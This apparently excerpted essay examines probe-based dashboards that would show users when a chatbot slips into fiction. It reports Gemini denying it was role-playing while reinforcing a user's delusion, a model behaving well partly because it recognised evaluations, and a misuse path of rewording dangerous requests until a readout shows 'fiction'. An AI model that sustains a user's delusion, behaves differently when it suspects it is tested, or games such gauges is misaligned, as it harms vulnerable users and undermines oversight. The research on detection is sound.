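Influence in both directions does not have to produce a runaway spiral. Suppose, for illustration, that both parties update at the same time and that each keeps a share *a* of its own previous paranoia, measured from some normal level:

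new user level = *a* × user level + 0.374 × chatbot level

new chatbot level = *a* × chatbot level + 0.450 × user level

In this simplified system, paranoia keeps growing only if

*a* + √(0.374 × 0.450) > 1

The square root is about 0.41, so *a* must be above 0.59 for an initial suspicion to grow. The suspicion eventually shrinks by about 9% per round if *a* is 0.5 and grows by about 11% if *a* is 0.7. So whether feedback ends in delusion may depend on how firmly the user and the model hold to what they have already said. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form overconfident beliefs on little evidence, and that isolation removes other people who might disagree.

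The simulation is weak evidence about human users because a language model played the user. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that it shows that GPT-4o-mini tends to adapt to paranoia in potentially unhelpful ways. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to encourage paranoia, so their conversations show what happens once a chatbot has adopted that character, not how it comes to do so. And since both sides were playing a role, neither was in a position to mistake the other's words for fact.

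Evidence about real people comes mainly from press reports and clinical experience. Two researchers who work in British mental health clinics have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. They do not know how common the problem is, and they point out that it is hard to tell from such cases whether the chatbot contributed to the illness or the early illness led the person to the chatbot.

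Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claim about what chatbots represent internally. When they write that a chatbot shares a delusion, they mean that it can play the part of an agent who holds that belief. Their explanation would work equally well if the model represented the whole exchange as a story, because the user would receive the same words.

### Real situations taken for invented ones

If Gemini did represent the conversations as fiction, it also made a mistake, because it treated a man in danger as a participant in a spy story. A model can make the same mistake even when no user holds a false belief. Developers test models with invented emails, companies and emergencies, and a model that has learned to recognise these tests may mistake a real emergency for one.

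Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, reports that the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. The researchers also found in its activations that representations connected with fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour there seems to have depended partly on treating the scenario as artificial.

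These experiments measured suspicion that a scenario is artificial, which is different from recognizing fiction. The user and the model both know that a story's events are made up, whereas a developer running a test presents invented events as real, and the model may or may not notice. A feature for fakery might therefore stay inactive during an openly requested fairy tale but activate on a clumsy fraud that someone really sent. Format is a confound here, as it was for Devbunova's probe, because real requests can look like tests, for example when a nurse pastes in a dosage problem with four possible answers.

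Classifying a scenario as unreal is dangerous when it leads a model to take less care. If the model still acts as though people could be hurt, little is lost if the classification is wrong. Gavalas's conversations could easily have been classified as unreal, since a captive superintelligence and a robot on a cargo flight are stock elements of science fiction. Implausible content is evidence that a story is invented, but it is much weaker evidence that the user knows it is invented. To respond well to a delusion, a model would need to represent whether the story is invented separately from whether the user knows that.

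### Settings, notices and reminders

Companies and lawmakers have tried to prevent misunderstandings without examining a model's activations. In March 2023, for example, Microsoft let users of Bing Chat, its search chatbot, choose a Creative, Balanced or Precise conversation style. It dropped these styles after renaming the product Copilot. Such a setting records what the user wanted at the start, but the user could immediately ask for a poem about a unicorn in Precise or the dose of a medicine in Creative.

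Another approach is to label everything as fiction. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, has long displayed a notice in its chats that what the characters say is made up. Since late 2024 the notice has also stated that the chatbot is not a real person and that users should treat all its words as fiction. This label fits role-play, but users of such services also ask sincere questions, and the answers may be true. For example, the notice still applies when a character stops the story to give someone the number of a crisis line.

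The law mostly addresses a different issue, whether users know they are talking to a machine. Dohnány and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires ways for users to know that they are talking to an AI system. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to display a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

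Rules like these would probably have done little to correct Gavalas's beliefs. He was an adult, so the three-hour reminders would not have applied to him. More importantly, he already knew that Gemini was an AI. His alleged delusion was that this AI was conscious, loved him and needed rescuing, which a notice reading "This is an AI" does not contradict. He needed to know that the agents, the truck and the captivity were invented.

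Some evidence suggests that the emphasis on whether a chatbot is human is misplaced for other users too. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people answered general knowledge questions with advice from a chatbot. Participants' beliefs about the chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their answers better than their beliefs about its consciousness did. Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may therefore not change how intelligent they think it is. But answering general knowledge questions is very different from having a delusion, and users who feel attached to a companion chatbot may respond differently.

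The Gavalas logs provide a limited test of stronger notices, because some of Gemini's interruptions did state that the role-play was fictitious. The conversation itself had prompted these interruptions, but Gavalas still held on to his belief. This doesn't show that notices are useless, because the same chatbot had also denied that it was role-playing and returned to the story after each interruption, so he received contradictory information from a single source. A consistent notice outside the chat window might have worked better, or he might have dismissed that too. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians teach patients to regard chatbots as role-playing systems. Patients would then at least hear the explanation before a crisis, and from someone other than the chatbot.

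A permanent notice cannot show users when a conversation changes mode, even if they all believe the notice. It is equally likely to appear whether the conversation is factual or fictional, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds of fiction. It can make users more cautious in general, but it does not help them distinguish the unicorn story from the question about narwhals that interrupts it. Users may also stop reading a notice that is always displayed.

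A timed reminder has the same limitation, because it appears at set intervals regardless of what is happening in the conversation. Gavalas and Gemini exchanged over 1,000 messages on one day. Spread over 16 waking hours, that is nearly 190 messages every three hours, and the story could begin or end at any of them. A notice can mark the change when it happens only if it depends on something that changes with the mode, such as the wording of the conversation or a reading from the model's activations.

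No American court has settled whether companies must provide such warnings. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that there are no common-law rulings on how chatbot developers should design their products, warn customers or respond to troubling exchanges. She expects a court will eventually have to consider whether companies such as Google and OpenAI owe it to their users "to raise a flag".

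## Showing the mode to users

Viégas wanted a display beside the chat that uses a signal from inside the model to show when a conversation turns into fiction. Nobody seems to have built and tested one, but researchers have built live displays of other internal properties and tested them with users.

### The dashboard proposal

Viégas and Wattenberg began their 2023 essay with the displays on ordinary machines. Ovens have thermometers, and a Tesla's screen shows the cars and lanes its software has detected, which helps drivers judge how much to rely on the software. Engineers deliberately built the Tesla's representation of the road, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that language models develop comparable representations during training, and that the most useful ones to display would be the User Model and the System Model.

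Portuguese can reveal part of the User Model because speakers often have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user who wanted advice on clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. The change would not have been visible in English, but a gauge could show it in any language. The fiction indicator belongs to the System Model. In the essay's mock-up of a chat with gauges beside it, an orange highlight marks a rapid switch from factual information to a more "fictional" response. The mock-up is only an illustration, since the essay reported no user studies and no evidence of a System Model in any large system.

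Viégas and Wattenberg preferred plain dials and lights to cartoon faces. A face would suggest far more than the data justify, and a dial also reminds the user that the chatbot is a machine. They expected clutter to become a problem, because researchers might learn to read many more properties than fit on a screen. As one remedy, they suggested showing a normally unimportant property when it suddenly shifts. This would suit conversational mode, which probably stays the same through most conversations. But if the indicator is usually hidden, users can't tell whether its absence means "factual" or "unsure".

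The essay also defends imperfect displays. At a stop light, the cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software can be wrong. A flickering mode gauge could be informative in the same way if the model's state were unstable. But it could also flicker because the probe was poor, and a user couldn't tell the difference.

### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a working research prototype built for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. TalkTuner displays the model's representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A mode readout would need most of the same parts.

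To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 of them, averaging 7.5 turns, each with an imaginary user of a given kind. To read a trait such as age, they added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation, as if the chatbot had begun to say it, and trained a probe on the activation at the last word. They also trained *control probes* on the end of the user's last message, without the added words.

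One experiment tested whether the probes' directions affected the model by steering it towards opposite kinds of user on 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe: accuracy on new conversations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe: accuracy on new conversations | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
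| Steering with the reading probe: success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering with the control probe: success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly less accurate at reading the traits but better at steering the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because these probes learned from activations that the model was about to use for many different tasks. The designer of a mode readout would face the same choice, and might accept slightly lower accuracy for a probe more closely tied to what the model does next.

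The dashboard sits to the left of the chat. Each trait starts as "unknown" and then shows the most likely category with a percentage. Users can pin a trait at 0% or 100% and have the chatbot answer again. A mode dashboard could similarly let someone who wanted only facts pin "factual". This control would need testing both early and late in conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues found that one steering direction had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras.

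Nineteen people tried TalkTuner, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window, the dashboard, and the dashboard with controls. After six turns, 78% of the dashboard's inferences about their age, gender and education were correct. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The six-turn figure was well below the dashboard's accuracy on the artificial conversations, possibly because real users reveal less about themselves than imaginary ones whom a language model was told to make recognisable. A probe for fiction trained on artificial conversations could also lose accuracy with real users, because they seldom announce that they are pretending.

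Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (an average rating of 6.11 out of 7), although five called it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers. For example, when one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model, and discovering stereotyped answers often reduced that trust, so a display that helps people find faults can reduce unwarranted trust.

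The same man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classed him as female. The dashboard had accurately reported the model's mistake. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, and it affects how one should grade a mode readout. If a user sincerely asks about unicorns and the model treats the exchange as a story, "fiction" is the correct reading. A researcher who graded the readout by the user's intention would mark it wrong, even though this is when the user most needs to see it.

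### From activations to an alert

A mode readout could work in five steps.

1. When the user sends a message, record the activation x at its last token, before the reply begins.
2. Apply a probe that has passed the tests for topic, style and wording, which gives p, the estimated probability of fiction.
3. Smooth the result, for instance by averaging it with the previous smoothed value: new s = 0.5 × old s + 0.5 × p.
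4. Switch the display to "fiction" when s rises above 0.6, and back to "factual" when it falls below 0.4. The gap between the thresholds stops the display from flickering when s is near one of them.
5. Alert the user when the display switches.

The next table applies these steps to a conversation with invented probe readings.

| What the user writes | p | s | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | 0.05 | 0.05 | Factual |
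| Where did medieval writers say unicorns live? | 0.65 | 0.35 | Factual |
| Tell me a bedtime story about one. | 0.95 | 0.65 | Fiction (alert) |
| What happened next? | 0.95 | 0.80 | Fiction |
| Do narwhals really have tusks? | 0.10 | 0.45 | Fiction |
| How long are they? | 0.05 | 0.25 | Factual (alert) |

Smoothing prevents a false alert on the second message, where the mention of unicorns raises the unsmoothed reading to 0.65, above the threshold. But it also delays the display by a turn when the user asks about narwhals, so a true answer is labeled "fiction". That wrong label would be harmless on a fact about narwhals but dangerous on a crisis line's phone number. Less smoothing would make the display react sooner but cause more false alerts. The probe would need a separate output for joking.

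A probe could also run while the model is writing, which would catch a reply that begins as an account of the legend and turns into a story. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for invented names, dates and citations in answers meant to be factual. They had Claude use web search to label these items as supported or not in long answers from several models, then trained linear probes to predict the labels from each token's activation. The probes run alongside the model's normal computation and add almost no extra computation.

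On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe ranked an invented item above a supported one 87% of the time. This rose to 90% when Obeso and colleagues also trained small additions to the model's weights. Semantic entropy, an established method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 71%. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented ones. The researchers consider this insufficient for production use.

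These results show that live readings from a large model are practical, but the experiments measured fabrication where the user wanted facts. They did not include stories, where an invented name is not an error. The experiments also suggest that a mode probe should be trained on whole conversations. Probes trained only on short trivia answers, no matter how many, did clearly worse on long text than probes trained on long text.

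However a probe is trained, the meaning of its readings may change during a conversation, as it did for the truth readings in the conversation about chakras. A developer could test for this while the display is running. Every few turns, the system would copy the conversation, add a plain request for a story to one copy and a plain factual question to another, and check that the probe still classified both correctly. If it didn't, the display should change to "unknown". The user would never see the copies, but each check would use extra computation. The test would catch a complete reversal more easily than a gradual loss of accuracy on ambiguous messages.

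### How often an alert would be right

If fiction is rare, most of a probe's fiction alerts will be false, even if the probe is accurate. Suppose that 2% of turns are fictional, and that the probe recognises 95% of fictional turns (its sensitivity) and 95% of factual turns (its specificity). In 10,000 turns, it would correctly flag 190 of the 200 fictional turns and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 factual ones.

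| When the display gives an alert | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe reads this turn as fictional | 200 × 0.95 = 190 | 9,800 × 0.05 = 490 | 28% |
| The probe reads this turn and the last as fictional | 200 × 0.95² ≈ 181 | 9,800 × 0.05² ≈ 25 | 88% |

Requiring two detections in a row removes most false alerts, but the calculation assumes that fiction lasts for several turns and that the probe's errors are independent. Errors within one conversation are seldom independent. If the probe misclassifies a question about medieval unicorns, it will probably misclassify the next one too. If half of all false detections recur on the next turn, the rule produces 245 false alerts instead of 25, and only 42% of alerts are correct. The rule also misses most stories that take a single turn, and Viégas's example was a single request about unicorns.

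The table counts an alert on every turn that meets the rule. Users would probably prefer one alert per story, but then a larger share of alerts would be false. Suppose the 200 fictional turns form 20 stories of ten turns each. If a single detection triggers an alert, there would be about 20 correct alerts and 466 false ones, because each story produces only one alert, while most false detections are isolated and still produce one each. Only 4% of alerts would be correct. If an alert requires two detections in a row, there would be about 20 correct alerts and 23 false ones, even if the errors were independent.

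The share of correct detections also depends on the service. If half of all turns were fictional, as they might be on a role-play site, 95% of single detections of fiction would be correct. Sincere questions might be rare there. If they made up only 2% of turns, an alert for "factual" would have the same 28% chance of being correct.

The most valuable alert would appear when the dashboard's System Model indicated fiction and its User Model indicated that the user was sincere. Such mismatches are probably much rarer than fiction. If they occurred in one turn in 1,000, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in only about 2% of its alerts. Users would soon learn to ignore the alerts, but the detector could still help a company choose conversations for people to review.

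### Reading the text instead

A developer could also base the display on a classifier that reads only the text. This might be a small network trained on labelled conversations, or a second language model that classifies the transcript as factual, fictional or playful. Anyone with the transcript could use such a classifier, whereas a probe requires access to the model's activations.

A model computes its activations from its weights and the text of the conversation, including any hidden instructions from the developer, so the activations contain no information about the conversation beyond what is in that text. A probe might add information about how this particular model has interpreted the text.

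| Situation | What the text shows | What a probe could add |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a bedtime story. | Clearly fiction | Nothing |
| The user asks to hear everything about unicorns, and the model has not replied yet. | Either mode is possible | Which kind of reply this model is likely to give |
| During a long role-play, the model denies that it is role-playing. | A line of dialogue or a sincere denial | Whether the model still represents the exchange as fiction |
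| The model gives confident details of an obscure legend. | It looks like a report | Whether the model represents its reply as invention |

Existing studies suggest that much can be inferred about a user from the text alone. Given only the text of the TalkTuner conversations, GPT-4 agreed with the intended age in 88% of cases, gender in 93% and socioeconomic status in 95%. The reading probes scored 98%, 94% and 97% on new conversations, although they had been trained on the labels and GPT-4 had not. GPT-4 couldn't reliably judge education unless a user stated it, while the probe reached 96%, which may mean that the probe had learned habits of the models that wrote the conversations. Chen and colleagues argue that their probes did more than pick up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in later layers. But later layers could also make clues from the text easier for a linear probe to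 use.

The detector for invented names offers similar evidence. Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's answers and found that the reading model's probe was usually almost as accurate on them as on that model's own answers. Most of the signal was therefore available without the activations of the model that wrote the answer. But the reading model was still a large language model with its own knowledge, so a simple text classifier might do worse.

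None of these studies seems to have compared a probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels. For conversational mode, a researcher could train both on the same conversations to predict whether the next reply will be factual or invented, and test them particularly on open requests such as Viégas's. The researcher would then check whether the two together predict better than the text classifier alone. If they don't, the text classifier would usually be the better choice even though the probe would take less compute to run, because outsiders can check the classifier and it doesn't need retraining for every new model.

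### Asking the model

Having the chatbot state its mode would be simpler still, but it may answer in character when asked within the conversation. Gemini both denied and confirmed to Gavalas that it was role-playing. A developer could avoid the character by giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, but that copy would be classifying the text and could not report on the original's state.

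*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, counts a self-report as genuine only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model also must not infer the answer from its own earlier output. For example, a chatbot that has written three pages about a unicorn can correctly say that it is writing fiction just by reading those pages, which would not meet this last requirement.

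Researchers added the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In some trials, the model reported the thought and named it before the concept could have appeared in its writing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this most often, in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported an injected thought. The researchers call the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

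If reports about mode were as reliable as reports about injected concepts, the chatbot would fail to report four out of five fictional turns. The few reports it made could be trustworthy, since the study found no false reports in 100 trials, but the true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if 2% of turns were fictional, only 12% of its reports of fiction would be right. Mode may be easier to report than an injected concept because it arises naturally and affects the whole reply. It may also be harder, because the researchers could choose how strongly to inject each concept. Newer models may do better, since the most capable models in the study generally did best. For now, a self-report is weaker evidence of mode than a good text classifier would be.

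### Trying live displays on users

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested whether showing people a chatbot's internal traits helps them design it. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting with it, about half saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers computed the chart from the model's activations at the end of the instructions.

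People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. After the chat, those who had seen it rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not. Yet they did not revise their instructions more often, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unwanted behaviour. This fits the main worry about such displays, which is that they make people trust a system more without helping them understand it. But the evidence for the rise in trust is weak. The difference in trust was the only one of ten comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.042), and trust did not grow significantly more during the session among those who saw the chart.

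The chart may also have made some scores look more reliable than they were, because it showed them all in the same style. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions asked for a trait. These differences explained 73% to 90% of the variation in five of the eight scores, but only 34% in the score for making things up. Shorter instructions also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A mode readout should therefore show how reliable its reading is, or show "unknown" when the reading is unreliable.

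The same researchers later tested a live version of the display in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a character willing to role-play. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. In the second, some people saw a chart that updated after every message, others saw a chart that stayed fixed, and a control group saw only definitions of the traits. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot on six traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity.

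Karny and colleagues measured how far these ratings were from the average internal scores during the conversation. Without a chart, ratings made after chatting were further from the scores than predictions made beforehand. Either chart reduced the error by about a third of a standard deviation, and the error was lower with the live chart than with the fixed one by a similar amount. Most of the benefit came in conversations with the role-playing character, whose traits were harder to judge. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while people with one did not. This is more encouraging than the earlier result, because a live display may reduce unjustified confidence.

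But the researchers judged the ratings against the same internal scores that the charts displayed, so participants could have come closer to the scores just by remembering the chart. The researchers reply that participants had to combine many readings into one judgement. That is true of the live chart, but it doesn't show that the scores accurately described the chatbot's behaviour.

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration, ignored the live chart, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its internal empathy score had been negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat the rating as a large error, but they acknowledge that the replies seem supportive. The score may have detected a coldness that the text hid, or it may have been wrong about a conversation unlike those used to validate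 it. A readout showing "fiction" beside a sober, factual-looking reply would pose the same problem. The researchers would need independent evidence, such as whether later replies became colder or more inventive, before deciding that the user was mistaken.

The live display also shows how alerts can become clutter. After each message, it marked the trait that had changed most, however small the change, with a caption and pulsing outlines in the chat and on the charts. This suited an experiment where people were supposed to watch for changes, but someone who wants help with a recipe would probably find it tiring. A mode readout could avoid this by alerting users only when the smoothed reading crosses a threshold.

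### Misuse

Viégas and Wattenberg considered that a readout might help people make a chatbot say something harmful. A user could reword a dangerous request until the readout showed "fiction", hoping the model would be less cautious with a story. They compare the readout to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to go faster but still makes driving safer overall. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary users. For requests that could do serious harm, a company could hide the readout but keep recording it.

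A provider could also misuse the display. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could make its chatbot seem safer by lowering the displayed level of sycophancy. With a mode readout, a provider might set the threshold for "fiction" so low that the label covered most harmful replies and worked as a disclaimer. Users couldn't detect this from the display, but an independent auditor could by running the probe on known conversations and comparing its output with what users saw.

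Training could also make the gauge misleading. If developers rewarded the model for keeping the gauge on "factual", the activations that the probe reads could change without the replies becoming any more factual. Users could also affect the readings by telling the chatbot what its gauge shows. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a social norm against telling a machine its own internal state, but a user who is worried by a warning will naturally ask the chatbot about it. That question would then affect the chatbot's activations and the next reading.
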